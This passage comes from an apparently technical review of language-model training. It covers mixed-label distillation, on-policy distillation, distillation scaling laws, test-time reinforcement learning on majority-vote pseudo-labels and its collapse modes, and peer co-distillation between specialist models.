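| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | Programming | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

Mixed labels beat soft labels for every teacher-student pair, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues found that students trained on mixed labels matched their teachers less closely on the teachers' own text, but exposure bias fell by enough to make up for it.

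The Gemma pair is weak evidence because its students scored about 25% on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, which is what guessing among four options would give. The mixed column also reports the best version of the method for each pair, which makes the gains look larger. With a fixed λ, the gain over soft labels was 1.7 points instead of 3.3 for the 3B Qwen student, and 1.0 instead of 3.0 for Llama.

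The other versions vary the mixture by position or over time. One sets λ, the soft label's weight, to 1 minus the teacher's highest probability, so the label is mostly hard when the teacher is confident. Another sets λ to the entropy of the teacher's distribution divided by the maximum possible entropy. When the teacher's top three probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the first rule gives a λ of 0.295, and the second gives about 0.07 if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the others have almost no probability. A third version starts with hard labels and gradually adds soft ones. A fourth, which did best for the 3B Qwen student, adds another term to the hard loss.

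### Bridges and gardens

Wang and colleagues explain the result by dividing the positions in a text into "bridges", where the next token must be exact, and "gardens", where several tokens would do. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can ruin a calculation, but changing "excellent" to "great" rarely matters. A student trained on soft labels may leave some probability on a wrong token at a bridge. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on fewer tokens, which helps at bridges but discards useful variety in gardens.

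The formal version measures how much damage each token does. Take a prefix s and force the teacher to write token a there, then let it write the rest as usual. The sensitivity κ(a|s) is the resulting increase in the student's average error, divided by how often the teacher reaches s. A prefix is a bridge if its sensitivities add up to more than some threshold. With d(a) for the absolute difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token a, the theorem is

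exposure bias ≤ average over the teacher's prefixes of [ Σₐ κ(a|s) · d(a) + C · (Σₐ d(a))² ]

A difference between the models therefore does more harm when κ is high. Wang and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, some mixture of hard and soft labels has a smaller bound than either alone.

Real language models have far too many possible continuations for anyone to compute κ exactly, so they also built small artificial dialogues, calculations and programs with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Hard labels had the lower error at bridges and soft labels had the lower error in gardens, as predicted. Overall exposure bias was as follows:

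| Text | Hard | Soft | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.064 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| Mathematics | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| Code | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.028 |

Most of the improvement over soft labels came from using hard labels at all. For code, mixing brought no further gain.

### Does the theory explain the gain?

The main difficulty is that sampled labels have the same expected loss as soft ones, apart from a constant, so changing λ should change only the noise in training and not the best predictions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the difference to finite data and the student's limited size.

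Their proof makes a stronger assumption, that the hard-label student eventually gives nearly all its probability to whichever token the teacher sampled at each position. A student could do this by memorising its training text, since most long prefixes occur only once. But a student that learned general patterns would end up close to the teacher's probabilities, including in gardens. The students here were trained with small LoRA matrices for only one or two passes through the data, so near-complete memorisation seems unlikely.

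The hard-label students produced sharper distributions than the soft-label ones. Partial memorisation might explain this, and so might the temperature used to sample the teachers' answers. People often sample text at a temperature below 1, which sharpens the distribution. At 0.7, the teacher's probabilities of (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) become about (0.798, 0.191, 0.011). If the hard labels came from a sharpened distribution like this, they no longer had the same expected loss as the soft labels, and adding them amounted to sharpening the target.

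The control experiments suggest that a general adjustment of this kind accounts for much of the gain. Entropy regularisation, which adds a term for the student's entropy at every position without distinguishing bridges from gardens, nearly matched the mixed labels:

| Student | Soft | Soft with entropy regularisation | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.9 | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 1B | 23.3 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
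| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 53.1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 46.8 | 47.4 | 48.0 |

There is some evidence that position also matters. For the 3B Qwen student, reversing the confidence rule, so that a confident teacher gave mostly soft labels, lowered the average from 53.8 to 51.8. Reversing the entropy rule lowered it from 54.3 to 51.1. But the confidence rule was only 0.2 points better than a fixed mixture.

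The bound has two problems. Its proof assumes that κ is never negative, but κ averages zero over the teacher's own choices, so the assumption holds only if κ is zero for every token. Using the absolute value of κ fixes this. The second problem is the constant C, which grows with the square of the answer's length and with the inverse square of the smallest probability of any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability is at most 1/50,000. For a 100-token answer, C is then at least 12 trillion times the largest possible error at a position, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a real student unless the student is almost identical to its teacher.

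The artificial texts can't fill this gap, because Wang and colleagues designed them so that the teacher is confident at the risky positions. In real text, a teacher can be confident about a harmless token, such as the second half of a long word, and uncertain about the first step of a proof, on which everything else depends. The evidence that mixed labels help is therefore stronger than the evidence for the explanation of why they help.

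### Mixed labels against on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias directly by training the student on its own prefixes, but it is slow because the student has to generate new text one token at a time. On the 3B Qwen student, Wang and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds per training step for hard labels, 14.1 for soft, 15.2 for mixed and 147.8 for on-policy distillation. The paper's 9.7-fold saving compares mixed labels with on-policy distillation. Mixed labels take about 8% longer per step than soft labels on the same text.

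The cheaper method was more accurate for only one of the four pairs on which they compared the two:

| Student | Soft, teacher's text | Mixed, teacher's text | Soft, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.9 | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 1B | 23.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 53.1 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 46.8 | 48.0 | 49.5 |

This may understate the benefit of on-policy distillation, because these runs seem to have used the student's text only about 30% of the time and the teacher's text for the rest. Adding hard labels to on-policy training raised the last three scores by another 0.3 to 0.7 points.

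### On-policy distillation in leading models

By 2026, on-policy distillation had become a standard stage in training reasoning models. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports that Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 all use it or something close to it. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which typically gives one reward for a whole answer, whereas a teacher model can score every token.

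Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced Qwen3's finding that on-policy distillation matches reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Estimates of the saving vary widely, presumably because they include different costs. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that distillation needs about a tenth of the computation, while *On Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a 50- to 100-fold gain in efficiency. Such comparisons favour distillation if they leave out the cost of training the teacher, which may have needed reinforcement learning.

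Bao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained teachers on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled them into students without this training. When teacher and student were the same size, the student's best accuracy was within half a point of that achieved directly by reinforcement learning.

The method also fails in several ways, one of which comes from how it rewards each token. In principle, a token's reward should include the rewards of all later tokens, because each token affects what the student writes next. Bao and colleagues note that modern implementations count only the immediate reward. That reduces noise but ignores a token's later effects, which are what would make it a bridge. According to *On Policy Distillation*, a summary of Fu and colleagues' paper, the token-level estimate is brittle on long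 tasks. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, also question whether the method can extend to such tasks. They rescue some failing runs by first training the student on the teacher's text, or by choosing prompts that suit the teacher.

Training can also stall. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs across several models and tasks in which the loss stopped falling while the student was still far from its teacher. In other runs, the student keeps getting closer to its teacher but its answers get worse. Bao and colleagues found that whenever a student's accuracy declined late in training, its average reward from the teacher was still rising.

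Another weakness is that the student gets no guidance on good approaches it never tries. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRD* that, before training, the student was 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher on prefixes that the teacher tends to reach than on its own prefixes. Exposure bias is the opposite pattern, but it concerns students that have already trained on the teacher's text.

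The proposed remedy is to use the teacher to replace some of the student's tokens during generation. The target distribution lies between the two models and is proportional to p_S^0.4 · p_T^0.6, where p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The student proposes each token, and the method replaces it only as often as needed for the text to follow the target. Suppose the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "car" are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the student and (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) under the teacher. The target is then about (0.64, 0.29, 0.07). The method keeps every "cat", 95% of "dogs" and 37% of "cars", and writes "cat" in place of the rest, so it changes 14% of tokens.

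The new method raised the average accuracy of six students on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.0 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. However, that baseline was weak, improving the untrained students by only 0 to 2.1 points in short runs with at most 320 tokens per answer. Doubling the baseline's training steps for one student lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 15.1%, compared with 16.9% for the new method.

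### When a teacher is worth having

All these methods depend on already having a good teacher. In pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of general text, a developer could instead spend the same computation on training the small model directly. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. The students learned from the teacher's full distribution on human-written text, while the directly trained models learned from the text's actual next tokens. The results therefore don't compare soft labels with teacher-written text.

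They fitted a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy L_S from its number of parameters N, its number of training tokens D and the teacher's own cross-entropy L_T:

L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c

A, B, a, b and c are fitted constants. The factor g depends on L_T and on the loss the student would reach without a teacher. As the student and its dataset grow, the second term shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. In this formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through L_T.

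Distillation was more efficient than direct training only if two conditions held. First, the student's training had to stay below a certain amount of data or computation, which was higher for larger students. With enough data, direct training catches up even if the teacher's computation isn't counted. Second, the teacher had to exist already or have other uses, such as teaching several students or serving customers. A developer who needs one small model and has no teacher is better off training it directly.

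Running the teacher can also take a lot of computation. As a rough rule, a model does 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it. Training a student with 1 billion parameters therefore takes about 6 billion operations per token, and running a teacher with 7 billion parameters adds another 14 billion. Distillation then takes about 3.3 times as much computation per token as ordinary training, unless the developer can store the teacher's labels and reuse them.

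As with image classifiers, a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond some point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. They attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference between the teacher's and student's ability to learn, which depends only partly on size. Bao and colleagues saw something similar in on-policy distillation. Their 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one, although the larger teachers were better at mathematics.

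## What happens when a language model trains on its own majority vote?

Distillation needs a teacher, and reinforcement learning normally needs a way to check answers. Without either, a language model can answer the same question many times and train towards its most common answer. This is self-training with an argmax label, but the label specifies only the final answer, which the model can reach through different chains of reasoning. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the method test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the correct answers.

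### How the method works

For each question, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses, sampled at random.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Every response whose answer matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The model trains on 32 of the responses, which makes the rewarded ones more probable and the others less.

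The updated model then votes again, so the pseudo-labels can change as it learns.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the question's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes a response more or less likely. If a share κ of the responses gave the majority answer, each of those responses has an advantage of √((1 − κ)/κ), and each of the others has −√(κ/(1 − κ)). If all the responses agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

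The table shows average accuracy before and after training on each benchmark's own questions. The first three benchmarks test mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
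| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The models did more than learn to repeat their first votes. On AMC, the 1.5B model's average accuracy ended more than 20 percentage points above that of its original majority vote. On MATH-500, the 7B model did nearly as well as one trained on the true answers to the same questions. Training on one benchmark also improved accuracy on the others.

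Some of the gain may have little to do with better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, barely more than its 22.3% on the hardest. Training raised these figures to 71.2% and 39.2%, and the average response to an easy problem shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The original model may often have reached the 3,072-token limit before stating an answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, also point out that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

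### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the 7B model's majority vote was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong response should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the vote, even if the vote is also wrong. This happened often because the model's wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of its responses.

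The 92% figure understates the harm of wrong votes. When the vote is wrong, every response with a reward of 1 is wrong, and each of those responses gets more weight in training than the others do. For example, if one response in six gave the majority answer, GRPO gives each of these an advantage of 2.24 and each of the others −0.45. So lucky hits can't fully explain why the method works on hard questions.

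### When more votes make the label worse

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case B is 1, and otherwise B is 0. The sampled responses may also happen to favour a different answer from the model's most probable one, which has probability V. For a question with two possible answers, the probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is

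U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When B is 0, this is simply V. When B is 1, it is 1 − V, because the vote can then be right only through an accident of sampling. If each response is right with probability p and the model writes m responses, then

V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

The table compares a model that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 40% of the time. The bound is loose, so the table also gives the exact values.

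| p | Responses (m) | B | Bound on V | Exact V | Label wrong (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 0 | 74% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 101 | 0 | 13% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 15 | 1 | 74% | 21% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 101 | 1 | 13% | 2% | 98% |

With enough responses to a question, the majority vote will almost certainly be the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. Over a whole dataset, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues include this share in the error bound of Menon and colleagues, where it acts like the bias of a poor teacher and doesn't shrink with more data. Without outside information, nobody can tell which labels are wrong, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

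Experiments are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found that training on AMC was steadier with 64 responses per question than with 16. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of the method in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. Their average scores were 34.4, 34.7 and 34.4 with 8, 16 and 64 responses, even though training with 64 took five times as long as with 8.

### Collapse onto one answer

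Training on a majority vote is prone to confirmation bias, because when the majority answer is wrong, training makes the model give that answer more often. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was below 1%. Its pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong, while agreement among its responses climbed towards 100% and its accuracy fell to zero.

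They ran the method on 30 combinations of model and benchmark and marked three as collapsed. That count leaves out some severe failures. For example, the same 1.5B model's score fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

A model can also learn to give the same answer to almost every question. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2 (one point for agreeing with the majority and one for a readable format), while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, it answered "1" to almost every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them.

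In some of these runs, the model still reasons correctly after it has stopped giving correct final answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science problems. The model correctly calculated that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and it received the full reward both times.

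Ye and colleagues explain how one answer spreads from question to question with a simplified model in which each answer's logit includes a term that is the same for every question. When "1" wins the vote on one question, training raises its term, which makes "1" more probable on every other question, so it wins more votes. Once all the responses agree, the advantages are zero and nothing in training reverses the change.

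Many training runs penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities, but this does little to stop the collapse. The penalty is summed over tokens, so it is much smaller for changing a one-token answer than for changing a long chain of reasoning. As expected, the model's answer tokens moved away from their original probabilities much faster than its reasoning did. The analysis shows that the collapsed state is stable and that feedback pushes the model towards it, but not that every run must collapse.

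A stronger model collapses less easily. With majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1% by the end of ten passes through the data.

### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues argue that looking at one question at a time exaggerates the harm from wrong votes, because each training step adds up gradients from many questions. For the Qwen3 models, trained on batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients caused the rest.

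They therefore compare the gradient of a whole batch under votes with its gradient under true answers:

G(vote) = (1 − β) · G(true) + E

Here β is the shrinkage, the part of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts roughly like a lower learning rate. E is the misdirection, the part of the update at right angles to the correct one. Its relative size, R = ‖E‖/‖G(true)‖, depends on how much the errors on different questions point the same way:

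R² = ε · (sₑ²/s_g²) · [1 + (εN − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (N − 1)ρ_g]

N is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the fraction whose majority vote is wrong. sₑ is the typical size of the errors, and s_g is the typical size of the correct gradients. ρₑ is the average cosine between the errors on two questions, and ρ_g is the same average for the correct gradients.

Suppose half the votes are wrong, sₑ equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), R falls from 0.29 with 256 questions to 0.10 with 2,560. If ρₑ is also 0.02, R falls only from 0.54 to 0.50 over the same range, and no batch size brings it below 0.50.

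Wilson and colleagues tested which case applies by calculating the vote and true-answer gradients from the same responses, using five models that had not yet trained on votes. Even with true answers, two batches of different questions give different gradients, so the agreement between those batches is the benchmark for the vote gradients. The last column gives the estimated cosine between the vote and true-answer gradients with unlimited questions. Sampling error can push this estimate above 1.

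| Model | True and true | Vote and true | Estimated cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

For every model, training on the majority vote and training on the true answers pushed the model in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch for Qwen3-4B, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but to a first approximation the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

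The comparison leaves out questions on which all the responses were right or all were wrong, because true answers then give no gradient. For Qwen3-4B, this removed 92 of 256 questions, including the hardest ones, where every response was wrong and so the vote was too. Adding the 92 questions back left the estimated cosine at 0.985, with an interval that still included 1, but raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. Votes on the hardest questions therefore seem to add noise without a consistent direction.

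### Shared errors

A second experiment kept the number of wrong rewards the same and changed only their pattern. Using Qwen3-1.7B, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the true rewards, either at random or by a rule that selected the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine with the true gradient.

| Rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
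|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Reversing a share ε of the rewards at random multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε. With 30% reversed, the expected update shrinks to 40% of its size. Its direction stays the same for any share below one half, so its cosine with the correct update should be 1, but the measurement at 30% was too noisy for a reliable interval. When the length rule reverses 30% of the rewards instead, the update points slightly away from the correct one.

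This difference largely reconciles the cancellation results with the collapses. Early in training, a model's wrong answers differ from question to question, so their effects mostly cancel. Once "1" starts to win votes on many questions, those errors all raise the probability of the same token, and larger batches no longer help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a similar case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 ten-option questions, each with a single letter. The questions shared one set of trainable weights, and most ended up with the same letter.

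The number of errors still matters when the errors are shared. The lower limit on R is proportional to ε, so if a model makes few mistakes, R can fall further before they dominate. This fits the slower decline of Qwen3-14B.

The two sets of experiments also differ in how often they repeated problems. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 questions, which covers less than a quarter of their 29,000 problems. Wang and colleagues went through the 30 AIME problems 240 times, and Ye and colleagues made several passes through their 7,500. If the same wrong vote recurs on every pass, its error can accumulate even if it cancels against other errors within a batch. In the 26-step run, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correct gradients and 0.001 for a random reward, so they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

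The equivalence is therefore local. It holds for a single update from a given model, and small differences between updates can still lead two runs to different places. After 20 steps, the gains on MATH-500 were:

| Measure of accuracy | Votes | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| One response | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 responses | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Training on its own majority votes mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting. The training also corrected some wrong majority answers. Of 66 held-out hard problems whose majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority answer afterwards, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone.

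Fresh votes were important, even though they were only slightly more accurate than old ones. At step 20, 35% of new majorities were correct, compared with 33% of majorities from the original model, but the new labels produced 98% of the correct update and the original model's labels only 63%.

### Rewards that follow frequency or confidence

The obvious softer reward for a response is the fraction of responses that share its answer. If half the responses give the answer 12, each of those gets 0.5 instead of 1. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority-vote reward can't contain more information about correctness than the answers themselves. But the same is true of any reward calculated from the answers, including a frequency reward, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two rewards is better.

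Unlike a model's own unaltered soft label, which gives no gradient, a frequency reward still favours the most common answer. Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Treating the final answer as one choice with three logits, the expected push on each logit under GRPO is:

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Answer frequency | 0.48 | −0.19 | −0.29 |

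The frequency reward penalizes the runner-up less than the majority vote does, but it strengthens A almost as much. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the frequency reward's push on A is only 0.06, compared with 0.25 for the vote, and the division then removes most of that difference.

Ye and colleagues tested a frequency reward as part of a larger method. The method also asks the model to compare pairs of its own solutions, which adds more votes, and masks the answer tokens so that training changes only the reasoning before them. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

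| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Full method | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| Hard vote instead of frequency | 34.6 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| No mask on answer tokens | 34.2 | 30.7 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

Replacing the frequency reward with a hard vote lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Removing the mask lowered them by 0.5 to 1.1 points and brought back the collapse, even with the frequency reward still in place. The gap would have been larger if the ordinary majority-vote scores had not been taken from the best checkpoint before the decline.

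Soft rewards showed no clear advantage in the gradient measurements either. Wilson and colleagues tested a random vote, which picks one response at random and rewards every response with the same answer. On average, this rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency. The resulting gradient had an estimated cosine of 0.961 with the true gradient, compared with 0.997 for the majority vote. They attribute the gap to the random vote favoring common answers on every question, whereas the majority vote errs only where the majority is wrong.

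Rewards based on the model's own confidence are riskier than majority voting. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, one such method collapsed in 11 of 30 combinations, while majority voting collapsed in 3. After a correction for response length, the estimated cosine between a confidence reward's gradient and the true gradient was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

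### Filters and two-stage votes

Filtering by agreement resembles a confidence threshold. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to steer the model away from other answers. This guards against weak majorities, where sampling error is common, but not against strong majorities that are wrong. For example, a model that answers "1" to every question would pass any agreement filter.

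Wang and colleagues keep every vote but make more cautious updates when agreement is low. They also store earlier unanimous answers and train on them again if a later vote contradicts them. Their method matched or beat the best of three others in 24 of 30 combinations, though every method collapsed in two of those 24. It addresses only V, the sampling error, and does not correct a wrong majority.

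*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage vote. The model first samples answers as usual. A temporary copy then takes one training step that lowers the probability of its most confident tokens, and samples answers again. If an answer's shares in the two rounds are a and b, its score is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if both shares are. Suppose a wrong answer falls from 50% to 15% while the right one stays at 30%. The wrong answer scores 0.23 and the right one 0.30, so the right one becomes the label.

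This works only if wrong answers are more fragile than right ones. After two passes through about 14,000 problems, average scores on eight benchmarks were:

| Model | Majority vote | Two-stage vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

Training was also more stable, but the runs were too short to show that collapse was prevented rather than delayed. A misconception that persists through the temporary step would still produce the majority answer in both rounds.

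### What has prevented collapse

The mask on answer tokens has the best evidence. With it, the three models in the main comparison stayed stable through ten passes, and Qwen3-14B finished at 80.3% instead of 75.1%. With partial masks, training was stable when the answer tokens received 25% of the usual gradient, declined slowly at 50% and collapsed quickly at 75%. The mask stops the model from learning to write "1" regardless of the question, but training still rewards reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer.

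A bonus for exploration can also prevent collapse if it is large enough. In the single-letter experiment, every run that began with varied answers collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times a predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 1.2 times the threshold. In some tests, a collapsed model needed a larger bonus to recover than a model with varied answers needed to avoid collapse.

Penalizing the model for moving away from a fixed copy of its original self limits the damage in theory. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that, with exact updates, repeating the majority reward changes nothing after the first update, so a correct minority answer loses probability only once. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the majority answer's probability rises from 50% to 73% and stays there. If the penalty is measured from the latest model instead, the probability rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. A weak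 penalty gives little protection in both cases, because the first update multiplies the majority answer's odds by exp(1/coefficient). That factor is about 22,000 at a coefficient of 0.1, and Ye and colleagues used 0.005.

None of these measures can determine whether a popular answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check with an external tool, which can correct a popular wrong answer before training rewards it. For example, running a calculation as a program gives information that doesn't depend on how many responses agree. The check has to be reliable, and another model's scores may not be. When Ye and colleagues used three separate models to score the steps of the reasoning, every training run collapsed within about 40 steps.

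## Can language models learn from peers whose answers nobody has checked?

Taking a majority vote among a model's answers can't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently, but a second model might. In Deep Mutual Learning, two image classifiers learned from true labels as well as from each other, which limited how far they could reinforce each other's errors. Some peer methods for language models use checked answers for the same purpose, while others don't use checked answers.

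### Written feedback between specialists

On-Policy Co-Distillation, the method of Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Tutor*, trains two models that are strong in different sciences. Byeon and colleagues made these specialists by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-8B on chemistry, physics or materials science. For each question, training goes through four steps:

1. The learner writes eight answers, which a program checks.
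2. The other model, acting as tutor, writes a short critique of each answer without revealing the solution.
3. A copy of the learner gets the critique in its prompt, along with one of the learner's own correct answers if there is one. It then computes a probability for every possible token at each position of the learner's text.
4. The learner, which sees only the question, trains to match those probabilities.

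The two models take turns as learner and tutor. The learner produces its own soft labels, and the tutor affects them only through its critique.

A poor critique can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model may teach only if it is close enough to the better model in both subjects. Its shortfall is

Δ = Σ (best score − own score) / best score

where the sum runs over the two subjects, and it must be no more than 0.2. Before joint training, the physics specialist scored 51.6 in physics and 37.3 in chemistry, and the chemistry specialist scored 48.6 and 56.3. These scores give shortfalls of 0.34 and 0.06, so only the chemistry specialist would qualify. (The method itself uses separate validation questions.) A second filter discards any critique that doesn't name a concept from the question, which removes about a quarter of them.

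The first filter seems to choose well. Critiques from models that failed it spoiled correct answers 2.4 times as often as critiques from models that passed. The scores for this pair were:

| Training | Physics specialist: physics | Physics specialist: chemistry | Chemistry specialist: physics | Chemistry specialist: chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 51.6 | 37.3 | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no peer | 52.6 | 55.4 | 54.3 | 62.8 |
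| Self-distillation, no peer | 51.1 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 69.9 |
| Self-distillation with peer feedback | 54.1 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 70.2 |

The physics specialist gained 21.6 points in chemistry with a peer, but it gained 19.4 without one. Across all three pairs of subjects, peer feedback raised each model's average by 0.2 to 2.5 points over the better of the two methods without a peer. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on both subjects with checked answers.

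### Token-level targets between specialists

In *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) let two models score each other's tokens directly. Both models start as copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles text and images. One copy trains on text problems and the other on image problems, both by reinforcement learning with checked answers. At intervals, each copy also answers the other's questions and receives the usual on-policy distillation reward for every token it writes, but its teacher is the other copy, which is still training, instead of a finished model. Training on checked answers continues during these exchanges, and at the end Gu and colleagues merge the two sets of weights into one model.

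| Training | Image problems | Text problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.0 | 55.8 | 54.7 |
| Image specialist alone | 55.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| Text specialist alone | 54.9 | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| One model, both kinds of problem | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Finished image specialist teaches text specialist | 56.0 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
| Finished text specialist teaches image specialist | 56.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
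| Peers, image copy only | 56.8 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| Peers, text copy only | 56.3 | 58.6 | 57.2 |
| Peers, merged | 57.0 | 58.8 | 57.7 |

Even without merging, both peers scored 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than either student of a finished specialist. The merged model beat each specialist in its own field. With a third copy for video, the merged model again had the highest overall score, 58.1, compared with 57.0 for distillation from three finished specialists.

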